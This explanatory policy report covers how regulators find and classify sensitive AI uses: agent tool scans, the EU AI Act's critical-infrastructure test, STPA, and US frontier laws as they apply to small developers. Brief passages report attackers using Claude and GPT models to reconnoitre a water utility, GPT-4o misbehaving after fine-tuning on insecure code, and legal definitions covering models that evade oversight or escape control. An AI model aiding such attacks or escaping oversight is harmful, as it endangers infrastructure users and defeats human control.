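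The number of payment servers grew roughly 34-fold, about as fast as agent tools of all kinds, which grew about 36-fold over the same period. Software development and other computing tools made up 67 per cent of the total, and most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations. Finance was the main exception, with more action tools for high-stakes occupations than the general pattern would predict. The search also found servers for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones.

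The method's main strength is that it gives early warning. A programmer published an unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into Claude and eight months before OpenAI built one into ChatGPT. The institute did the research with the Bank of England. A regulator that noticed the first payment tools in the same way would have had time to prepare.

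### What the scan leaves out

Many companies write their own connections for agents and never publish them, so Stein treats the results as a lower bound. The most sensitive tools may be the most likely to stay private. The results would also miss a chlorine doser that doesn't use a language model.

Download figures covered only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. They exclude tools that run on someone else's computer and connections already built into chatbots. They also count installations, not uses. A company that sets up a new virtual computer every morning might download a tool each time without using it, while another might install a payment tool once and make thousands of transfers.

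The calculation also treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. Someone who installs a server only to check a bank balance therefore adds to the count for its money-transfer tool. Stein concludes that the figures may mostly show what programmers are trying out.

General-purpose tools are a growing problem for the method. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent with a web browser might book a train or operate a pump through its control page, and the catalogue entry would be the same either way. Agents are also starting to write tools. By February 2026, 62 per cent of new servers showed signs of AI assistance. If agents begin to make tools as needed without publishing them, scanning public software will stop working.

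### RAND's planned map of biological tools

Scientific papers are another public source, and Epoch AI used them for its survey of biological models. Such surveys start to go out of date as soon as they are finished. RAND is trying to replace the one-off Global Risk Index with a continuously updated map, the Risk Index Observatory.

RAND eventually wants automated web searches to find new tools almost as soon as they appear. A language model trained for the field would read the technical descriptions and help decide which tools experts should examine first. The experts would then assess what each tool can do, how easily people can get it and how they might misuse it. Developers could also enter details of their model and release plans into a separate calculator, which would suggest safeguards. RAND says the result would not certify that a model is safe.

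RAND describes the observatory as in development, and no public version appears to have been available by early December 2026.

Continuous searching suits a field as open as biology, but it would be much less useful for water treatment, where suppliers have little reason to write papers about their software.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

Comparing two incomplete lists of sensitive uses can give a rough idea of how many remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

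Suppose one team searches contracts and finds 200 sensitive uses in a country. Another team surveys operators and finds 150, of which 30 are also on the first list. If the lists are independent, the 150 should be a fair sample of all the uses. One in five of them (30 out of 150) is on the first list, so the first team has probably found about one in five of the total. The total is therefore about 1,000:

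200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different uses (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 are missing from both. With only 30 shared entries, chance alone could move the estimated total anywhere from roughly 700 to 1,300.

The estimate can be much further off if the lists are not independent or the teams match entries badly.

| Uses on both lists | Estimated total | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
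| 60 | 500 | Both teams find famous companies more easily |
| 30 | 1,000 | The lists are independent |
| 20 | 1,500 | The teams fail to match ten entries because the names differ |
| 5 | 6,000 | One team mostly searches hospitals and the other mostly utilities |

Matching entries from different inventories is difficult. Brookings had to match the 2024 and 2025 federal inventories by agency and name because some agencies had not given their uses permanent reference numbers.

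The first problem in the table is probably the most common, because almost every search method finds large organisations more easily than small ones. Some uses may also have no chance of appearing on either list, such as a model hidden inside a controller that its owner thinks of as ordinary equipment. Both problems make the estimate too low, so investigators who have matched their entries carefully should usually treat it as a minimum. The estimate also counts trivial and deadly uses equally, so investigators would still need tests for ranking what they find.

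### Who should see the map?

A detailed map of sensitive uses would also help attackers. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that attackers with limited resources look for targets where an attack would do the most damage, succeed most easily and carry the least risk of escalation. A public list of waterworks that named the software each one used, and noted which had no independent shut-off, would show them where an attack would be most damaging and where it would be easiest. CISA and its partners warn that collecting operational data in one place can help an attacker plan a more precise attack on equipment.

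Secrecy gives only partial protection, because attackers can do their own research. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports on a campaign in 2025 and 2026 against Mexican government organisations, including a water utility in the Monterrey area. The attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help them do reconnaissance and move through office networks they had broken into. Hiding a utility's use of AI may therefore achieve little, though it is still worth hiding unrepaired weaknesses.

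Governments usually restrict access to part of the information. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the EU database's section on AI in policing, migration and border control. British public bodies can leave out details that might endanger safety or help people cheat a system. RAND plans to publish summaries on its observatory's website and reserve detailed assessments for trusted governments. A map of infrastructure could similarly give the public totals for each type of use and restrict names, locations and software versions to inspectors.

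Restrictions also keep out people who might find faults. Independent researchers exposed the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model, and lawyers for the accused challenged Michigan's fraud software. If a police system wrongly flags someone, that person may be unable to look it up in a closed register. Even partial secrecy can reduce trust. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less about its safeguards in 2025 than a year earlier. This gave Friedler "a lot less confidence" that staff were taking care.

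A closed register is an attractive target for hackers. Dividing the records among national authorities limits how much one theft can reveal, but makes it harder to notice that waterworks in several countries depend on the same supplier.

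## How is it decided that a use is sensitive?

Once a regulator knows which AI systems people use, it still has to decide which uses need special care. It can go by the sector, by the job the system does, or by what would happen if the system failed. Each is a simple rule that gets some cases wrong.

| Approach | Rule: a use is sensitive if... | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | it belongs to a listed sector, such as health care or water | Software that plans a hospital canteen's menus counts, but a talking teddy bear does not |
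| Function | the system's job is to prevent or limit danger | Software that adjusts a gas boiler's flame to save fuel does not count, although a fault could fill a house with carbon monoxide |
| Consequences | the system's failure could cause serious harm | An app that makes fake nude images does not count, because it does harm when it works |

A list of sensitive sectors is the easiest to apply, because a company knows whether it runs a hospital or a waterworks, but the list leaves out most of what makes a use dangerous. Classifying uses by function is more precise but leaves much of the decision to the developer, who writes the description of the system's purpose.

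People worry about consequences, but someone has to trace them, and with enough steps almost any failure can lead to a death. For example, a fault in a hospital's calendar software might delay the appointment at which a doctor would have found a cancer. A rule based on consequences therefore needs a limit on how many steps count. Misuse needs a separate rule because it doesn't require a failure, which is why RAND's ratings of biological tools cover what someone could do with a tool that works.

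### The EU test for critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act combines the three approaches. It calls sensitive uses "high-risk" and will attach extra duties to those in infrastructure from December 2027. A developer has to answer four questions:

1. Does the system belong to a listed area? The areas are critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
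2. Does the developer intend it for managing or operating that infrastructure?
3. Would it be a safety component there?
4. Does one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) of the Act apply?

The system is high-risk if the answer is yes to the first three and no to the last.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would answer these questions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission took comments until 23 July and, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, promised a final version by the end of the year. Its online summary, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still describes the text as a draft.

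A system's intended purpose depends on what the developer writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A developer cannot avoid the high-risk category by forbidding a use in its terms of service while promoting that use elsewhere. Under the draft, if a company sells an assistant as suitable for every kind of work and does not clearly exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended wherever they are feasible and foreseeable. A waterworks that uses an assistant meant for office work to control its pumps may take on the developer's legal duties.

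Under the Act, a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. *AI Act Update*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the difference with a lift. Software that watches the cables for wear and stops the lift has a safety function. Software that controls how fast the doors close does not, but it is still a safety component because a fault could injure someone. Software that only chooses the order in which the lift visits floors is not a safety component.

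The boiler software is one of the European Commission's examples. Its purpose is to save fuel, so a rule based only on function would miss it. But the Act covers it if a fault could cause a fire, an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. The Act does not cover software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits, because the worst result is a cold house or a high bill.

The draft is stricter for infrastructure. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system counts only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. Software that only informs staff or improves efficiency does not count, nor does software used solely for cybersecurity.

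The draft also requires that a national government has designated the operator a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, from which the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure. The same pressure sensor could therefore be high-risk at a city's water company but not at an undesignated utility in the next town. Governments choose critical entities partly by how many people depend on them, so a small town's waterworks might well not be designated, even if its software is dangerous.

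Operators can demand high-risk compliance in a contract, but they do not have to tell suppliers whether they have this status, so a supplier may not know whether its product is high-risk. Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), from a company that sells compliance software, argues that the Act does not obviously contain this condition, so a regulator or court might reject it.

Article 6(3) exempts a system that only:

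- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
- prepares material for a later assessment.

These exceptions do not apply to systems that profile people. They matter most in areas such as hiring, where software that extracts details from a CV may be exempt but software that ranks applicants is not. McCann FitzGerald explains that they rarely matter in infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a power station does more than a minor supporting task.

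A developer who claims an exception must register the system and document the reasons. A developer who decides that its product was never a safety component leaves no such record, so inspectors may never learn of the decision. Modulos points out that this gives developers a reason to avoid claiming an exception.

### Where the Commission draws the line

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies the test to about 20 cases, including these five.

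| System | High-risk? | The Commission's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water system | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Software that analyses traffic but does not change the lights | No | It only provides information |
| Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline | No | Separate safety systems keep working without it |
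| Forecast of grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to the possible harm |

The pressure sensor passes every step, so it is high-risk as long as the operator is a critical entity. Water supply is a listed area, the developer intends the sensor to monitor the pipes, and the monitoring protects people, since a burst main can flood homes and low pressure can let dirty water in through cracks. None of the exceptions applies.

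The pipeline software meets the conditions on area and purpose but is not a safety component. It uses operating data to predict when parts will need attention. If it misses a failing valve, other equipment should still detect a leak or a dangerous change in pressure and shut off the gas. This reasoning is sound when the software is sold, but the operator might later trust the forecasts enough to cut back inspections, as a railway might with wheel bearings. The software would then matter much more to safety, even with the same code.

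The grid forecast predicts the gap between electricity supply and demand over the next interval. Staff use it to plan, and it influences companies that trade electricity. The European Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead both groups, affect grid stability and disrupt the power supply. But it does not classify the forecast as high-risk, because the harm would come only after people had acted on the error and other safeguards had failed.

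Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile, so a developer with a similar product could find support for either answer. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. Yet the Commission excludes another anomaly detector because a human operator checks the results, which would often be true of the high-risk one as well. It also excludes a traffic analysis tool partly because the traffic system can work without it, but includes software that spots heavy vehicles on weak bridges, which it describes as an extra safety measure that the bridge can operate without.

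### Does the test miss indirect harm?

The requirement for a direct link leaves out some ways infrastructure could fail. Suppose ten electricity companies each use software to predict how much power their customers will need, and each forecast is typically wrong by 150 megawatts. The grid has 1,000 megawatts in reserve. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out and the total error is typically about 470 megawatts (150 × √10), which the reserve can cover. But if all ten forecasts use the same faulty weather data and are each 150 megawatts too low, the shortfall is 1,500 megawatts. No single forecast is dangerous, so assessing each product separately would not find the problem.

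Small effects can also add up over time. Software that saves energy by switching water pumps on and off more often might send a few more pressure surges through old pipes every day. A main could burst years later even though no single command was unsafe.

The draft partly covers combinations of systems. Modulos quotes a passage that treats linked systems, including groups of AI agents, as one system if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. This stops a developer from splitting a high-risk product into parts that look harmless. The passage would probably not cover ten companies that bought their forecasts separately and never linked them.

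There are good reasons to draw a line near this one. The European Commission wants the high-risk category to be "limited and proportionate", and almost everything in a grid control room can affect the electricity supply through a long enough chain of effects. Without a limit, the category might include demand forecasts, trading software and even staff rotas. Regulators would have many more files to check, and operators might give up forecasts that make the grid safer. Grid operators also hold reserves against forecasting errors.

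These reasons are convincing for one company's forecast on a grid with ample reserves, but much less so for a product that most of the market uses, because its errors will not cancel out. Counting how many operators rely on a product would identify such cases without making every forecast high-risk. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and has some power to add to it, so it could add widely shared forecasts if the evidence supported it.

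### How much a decision depends on AI

American federal agencies have a different test for their own AI, set out in an April 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, health and safety, access to public services, or critical infrastructure. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of dams, power grids and traffic control. An agency can overturn that presumption by documenting why the particular use does not meet the definition.

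This test could cover the grid forecast. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest. If its staff relied mainly on an AI forecast to decide how to balance the grid, the forecast might be high-impact even though it controlled nothing. The policy applies only to federal agencies, so it would not cover a city-owned utility that used the same software.

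The weak point is the phrase "principal basis", which agencies have often cited when removing uses from the category. An official can truthfully say that a person makes the final decision, even if that person nearly always accepts the software's answer. Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when staff were involved. A better check would be to count how often staff overrule the software and how often they are right when they do.

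Companies can also classify uses before they sell anything. Microsoft requires employees to report a planned product or sale for a "sensitive uses" review if it could seriously affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, injure someone physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. A central team then advises whether to go ahead and on what conditions. Microsoft said in 2024 that the team had received more than 900 cases since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023.

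The review can reach different decisions about the same technology in different settings. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. Smith expected the software to misidentify women and minorities too often. But Microsoft agreed to supply a prison, where it judged the technology safer because the setting was limited. A list of sectors that included law enforcement would have treated the two cases alike.

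A company that reviews its own sales has an interest in approving them, and outsiders can see only the cases it chooses to describe. The company also cannot review a use that a customer invents after the sale. Most small developers have no review team, but a start-up could ask Microsoft's three questions in an afternoon. Asking about physical injury would be enough to show that the chlorine software needs closer study.

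### Risk assessments that did not measure risk

Officials could more easily classify uses by their consequences if they knew how likely each failure was and how much harm it would do. In December 2024, GAO reported on 17 AI risk assessments that nine federal agencies had written under President Biden's 2023 order. They covered all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, with a separate assessment for elections. GAO checked whether each assessment included six basic steps.

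| Step | Assessments that fully carried it out, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify possible risks, including how likely they are | 0 |
| Measure the level of risk from both likelihood and size of harm | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 |

Most of the assessments described threats, weaknesses and possible effects, but only one considered likelihood. None combined the likelihood and size of the harm into a measure of risk, so an official who read all 17 would not have learned whether a model at a dam deserved attention before one at a hospital. GAO did not reveal which agency wrote which assessment, because the contents could be sensitive.

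The agencies had only 90 days for the assessments and an incomplete template from the Department of Homeland Security. Officials also said they had little past data. The department agreed to improve its guidance and planned to finish by the end of March 2025. President Trump revoked the order behind the assessments in January 2025, the month the second round was due.

Even a rough ranking would have been useful if the agencies had explained their reasons, though better guidance would not have produced the missing data.

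### Looking for danger in the whole system

Engineers can find many dangerous situations without knowing how likely they are. One method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of everything that controls the process, including people, and the information each controller receives. For each command a controller can give, they ask when it could be dangerous, even if no part is broken. Finally, they work out why a controller might give a dangerous command.

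Suppose a town installs AI to shorten queues at a junction next to a railway crossing. The software works well, the crossing gates work, and a separate device prevents conflicting green lights. But on a busy afternoon, the software gives more time to the main road, and the queue on the side road backs up across the tracks. An analyst using STPA examines the side road's green light in four ways.

| How the command could be unsafe | What could happen |
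|---|---|
| The software does not give it | Cars stay on the tracks as a train approaches |
| The software gives it in the wrong situation | Cars drive onto the crossing although the road ahead is full |
| The software gives it too late | The queue starts to move only after the gates have closed |
| The software ends it too soon | The last car is still on the tracks |

The analysts would then look for causes. They might find that the AI receives no signal when a train is coming and has no sensor to detect a queue on the tracks. The town could connect the two systems and add a fixed rule that clears the side road before every train, whatever the AI recommends.

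A similar accident happened without any AI. In 1995 a commuter train hit a school bus in Fox River Grove, Illinois, and killed seven students. The bus had stopped at a red light with its rear over the tracks. Federal investigators found, among other problems, that the traffic lights did not give vehicles enough time to clear the crossing before a train arrived. Separate checks of the lights and the railway signals could easily have missed this, because the danger came from how their timings interacted.

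STPA would also catch a case that the Commission's draft leaves out. If the AI only recommended timings and a town employee entered them, the software would resemble the traffic analysis tool that is not high-risk, but the queue on the tracks would be just as long. An STPA diagram would include the employee, and the analysts would ask whether that person could see the railway.

The method cannot replace a legal list. It takes skilled people days or weeks, two teams may find different problems, and the results apply to only one junction or plant. It does not estimate probabilities, so it cannot rank thousands of uses across a country. A short list can identify the systems that need such an analysis, as long as regulators can add systems it missed.

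## Which laws reach specialised systems and smaller developers?

American frontier laws cover only a few very large companies. The EU's AI Act will also cover small firms whose products have high-risk uses, but not before December 2027. Until then, small developers are mostly subject to older laws, such as those on medical devices, vehicles and defective products, which apply whether or not a product contains AI.

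### State frontier laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general outputs and have many possible uses. The law therefore does not cover software that only drives cars or doses chlorine, however much computation its developer used.

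Most of the duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish basic information about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

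The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most accidents. To count, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaped control. If people died because a power company relied on a frontier model's bad forecast and a city lost its heating, their deaths would probably not count.

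A start-up that only writes instructions for another company's model is not a frontier developer, because it has not trained a frontier model. The status of companies that fine-tune such models is less clear, because the law adds the computation for fine-tuning to the original total. The law firm Cooley's briefing *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises these companies to check whether they are covered. The definition seems to require the company itself to have used the 10²⁶ operations, which would exclude almost every small developer.

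New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in amended form in March 2026, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike SB 53, the text published by the New York State Senate exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. The exemption makes little difference now, because even the largest biological models in Epoch AI's survey were far below the threshold.

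An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered some models made through distillation, a cheaper technique in which developers train a model to imitate a frontier model. Legislators removed that provision. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law, which requires outside audits.

These laws apply to very few models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reported that in May 2026 Epoch AI's list contained three models above 10²⁶ operations, from xAI and OpenAI. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the true number may have been higher.

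California's politicians knew that SB 53 left out smaller models. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it targeted. A year later he signed SB 53, which does not cover those models either. The legislature acknowledged in the law's opening section that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

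A draft of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to propose a remedy after finding such a risk, but legislators dropped this clause. Under the final law, a state department must report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need updating (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

### Proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no frontier law by early December 2026. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still in committee in September, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

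The bill would divide developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers in each higher tier would also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
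| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish a safety framework; have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Give an independent assessor continuing access |

The bill's thresholds are based on revenue and spending over three years. Officials could raise them by regulation, but the summary includes no power to lower them. Without a new act of Congress, officials could therefore exempt more companies but could not add a small developer whose model turned out to be dangerous.

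The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, for example by requiring an independent cut-off wherever software controls a chlorine pump. A June draft would have blocked any state law that specifically regulated AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) pointed out that rules about use sometimes require developers to change how they train or test a model, so the draft could have affected those rules too. The July bill mostly avoids this problem because it blocks only rules about frontier AI.

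Stricter proposals may follow in 2027. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, says members of the new Congress want tougher AI regulation but would have to get it past a presidential veto.

Congress has acted on one harm from small applications. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, shows one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove such images on request, but it does not ban the apps that make the fakes.

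### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. If a start-up builds an AI nursing assistant on a frontier model, both sets of rules could apply, the first to the model's provider and the second to the start-up.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and have a copyright policy. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the model's provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and CSIS counted about 15 models between the two. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, whatever the developer's size.

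The rules for high-risk uses apply to the developer of the chlorine software if the software qualifies as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The developer must manage the risks, test the software's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers also have duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Orrick explains that a system in a listed use that is already on sale by the 2027 date has to comply only if its developer substantially changes it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. A supplier could therefore start selling dosing software to private companies in November 2027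 and not have to comply for years, as long as it didn't substantially change the software.

Small firms get concessions but no general exemption from the high-risk rules. They can use simpler documentation and a simpler quality system, and they get priority access to regulators' testing schemes. The EU has extended this help to companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small firm.

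Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems without reasonable safeguards if users could foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with them. The ban could therefore apply both to a specialised "nudifier" with one anonymous creator and to a general-purpose chatbot.

### When does changing a model make a firm its provider?

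European Commission guidelines from 2025 set a rough test for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. A company becomes the provider of the modified version if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Its duties as a provider then cover only the changes.

Few small developers will reach that limit. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third is 10²⁴ operations. Renting the chips to run that many would cost about $1.8 million, far more than fine-tuning usually costs.

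The test measures how much computation a company used to change a model, not the effect of the change. Training GPT-4o on the insecure-code examples that made it misbehave would use far too little computation to meet it. The rules for high-risk systems are stricter on this point, because a company can become the provider by substantially modifying such a system or by giving another system a high-risk purpose, however little computation that takes.

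### Does the AI Act cover ESM3?

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the American company EvolutionaryScale. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and researchers can download it for free. The two larger versions run on the company's servers, with safety filters. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act's rules on general-purpose models probably do not apply to ESM3.

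Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can be classed as having systemic risk. It must show "significant generality" and do a wide range of distinct tasks, but the Act doesn't specify whether tasks within a single science are enough. One explanatory passage suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify, which favours including ESM3. But another passage gives text, audio, images and video as its examples.

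The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. They propose treating a model as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. They also exclude models made specifically for physical systems, such as the weather. Under the guidelines, neither kind of model triggers the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, even though the Act's criteria for designating risky models mention biological sequences.

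The conclusion is sound, but one of the paper's figures appears to be wrong. It gives the training compute of the smallest version as 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, which is almost certainly the figure for the largest, with 98 billion parameters. A standard estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token, a small unit of training data. The paper gives 771 billion tokens:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹

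That is about a fifteenth of the Commission's threshold, so the downloadable version probably fails both parts of the test. This strengthens the conclusion but weakens one of the paper's proposed remedies, dropping the language requirement from the guidelines. That change might cover the largest version but not the one anyone can copy, which is the version that most worries Qureshi and colleagues.

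They think the easiest short-term remedy is a direct decision by the Commission. Because the guidelines are not binding, the Commission could declare ESM3 general-purpose under the Act's own definition and then designate it as a model with systemic risk. But it would need evidence that ESM3's abilities are comparable to those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, but they relied on the model's documentation and their own judgement, and ran no experiments. EvolutionaryScale also removed virus sequences from the downloadable version's training data, which should make that version less useful for designing viruses.

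Many university tools may also be outside the Act because it exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Better wording in the guidelines would not remove that exemption.

### Older laws that already apply

Whether medical-device law applies depends mainly on what a product is for. In the United States, the FDA's clearance rules apply to companies of any size. In 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from Prenosis, a small Chicago company. But a 2016 law exempts some software if doctors can check the reasons for its advice themselves, and Epic sold its original sepsis model without clearance.

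American carmakers certify their own vehicles before sale, but the federal road safety regulator can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect, including one in software. In 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some of them hit gates and chains.

Under aviation law, engineers assess the worst result each failure could have, and the worse it is, the more safety work they must do. A failure that could bring down an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Software that could cause such a failure needs the most thorough checks, while software that only shows films to passengers needs hardly any. A small supplier has to meet the same standard as a large one. Machine learning fits poorly into this system, because engineers normally trace each piece of code to a written requirement, and nobody can do that for a model's parameters.

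Electricity law applies mainly to the companies that run the grid. In 2003, conventional alarm software failed in an Ohio utility's control room, and the operators did not realise that power lines were shutting down. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people. Congress then made reliability standards compulsory for the high-voltage grid, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day. Grid companies must meet these standards whatever software they use, but the standards generally do not cover local distribution lines and do not directly bind most software suppliers.

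Product liability law lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and AI. Claimants must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes one too hard to prove. American law varies by state, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, over a teenager's suicide.

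Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but the incentive is weaker for a small firm. If a fault causes €10 million of harm and the firm has only €2 million in assets and insurance, the victims bear most of the loss.

### One small firm under each law

Suppose a firm with 20 employees and €4 million in yearly revenue sells software that sets chlorine doses automatically. It trained the software's AI model itself on readings from water plants, and its customers are utilities in the United States and the EU.

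| Law | Does it apply to the firm? | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law | No | The firm has not trained a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | No | The same reason |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | No | The model does one job |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Probably, for new sales from 2 December 2027 | The firm assesses its own product; most breaches could cost it up to €120,000 |
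| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | It must report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, and meet wider security rules from December 2027 |
| US drinking-water law | Not directly | The utility must keep chlorine within legal limits, whoever wrote its software |
| US medical, vehicle, aviation and electricity rules | No | The product is outside all four fields |
| EU product liability | Yes, for products sold from 9 December 2026 | People whom a defect injures can claim compensation |
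| US product liability | Possibly | The answer depends on the state and the court |

The EU's high-risk rules may not apply here, because the utility may not be a critical entity. In the United States, no federal law requires anyone to test the software before the firm sells it, although some states review changes to treatment plants. Federal law requires water systems to assess the risks to their automated equipment, but only if they serve more than 3,300 people.

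Most of the answers would stay the same if the firm built its product on another company's model. The frontier laws would then help the firm indirectly, because the model's provider would have to publish the intended uses and any restrictions, though it would not have to test the model at a waterworks.

### Should small firms be exempt?

The simplest argument for an exemption is cost. If the paperwork for a high-risk product cost €100,000, it would take 2.5 per cent of the 20-person firm's yearly revenue, but only 0.0025 per cent for a company with a thousand times the revenue. Some small firms would leave the market. With fewer suppliers to choose from, more utilities would depend on the same product and be exposed to the same faults.

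Regulators also have limited staff. New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of supervising them, which is practical because they are few and rich. Supervising thousands of small suppliers would take far more inspectors, and the suppliers could not pay for them. If a rule isn't enforced, only careful firms bear the cost of complying. In the EU, national authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office takes over mainly when the same company built both the general-purpose model and the product, or when the AI is part of a very large online platform.

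These arguments are convincing for the frontier laws, whose duties would make little sense for a company that has never trained a powerful model. Representative Scott Franklin, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". But revenue is a poor guide to the danger of software that controls equipment. If the 20-person firm supplied 50 utilities with 40,000 customers each, one fault could affect two million people. A much larger company whose software only plans canteen menus could do far less harm.

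A better approach is to scale duties to the possible harm, as aviation law does. A supplier whose software only recommends a dose might have to explain the software's limits to customers. If the software sets the dose, the supplier might have to show that an independent cut-off works. If hundreds of utilities use it, an outside engineer could also test each major update. The cut-off would probably prevent more harm than a long risk report, and cost less.

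Under this approach, regulators would need engineers who understand water treatment as well as AI, because they could not leave suppliers to rate their own products. Small firms would still need help with the cost, such as free templates, shared testing and more time to comply. The EU's high-risk rules already base duties on a system's use and concessions on a firm's size, but they may miss the smallest waterworks.
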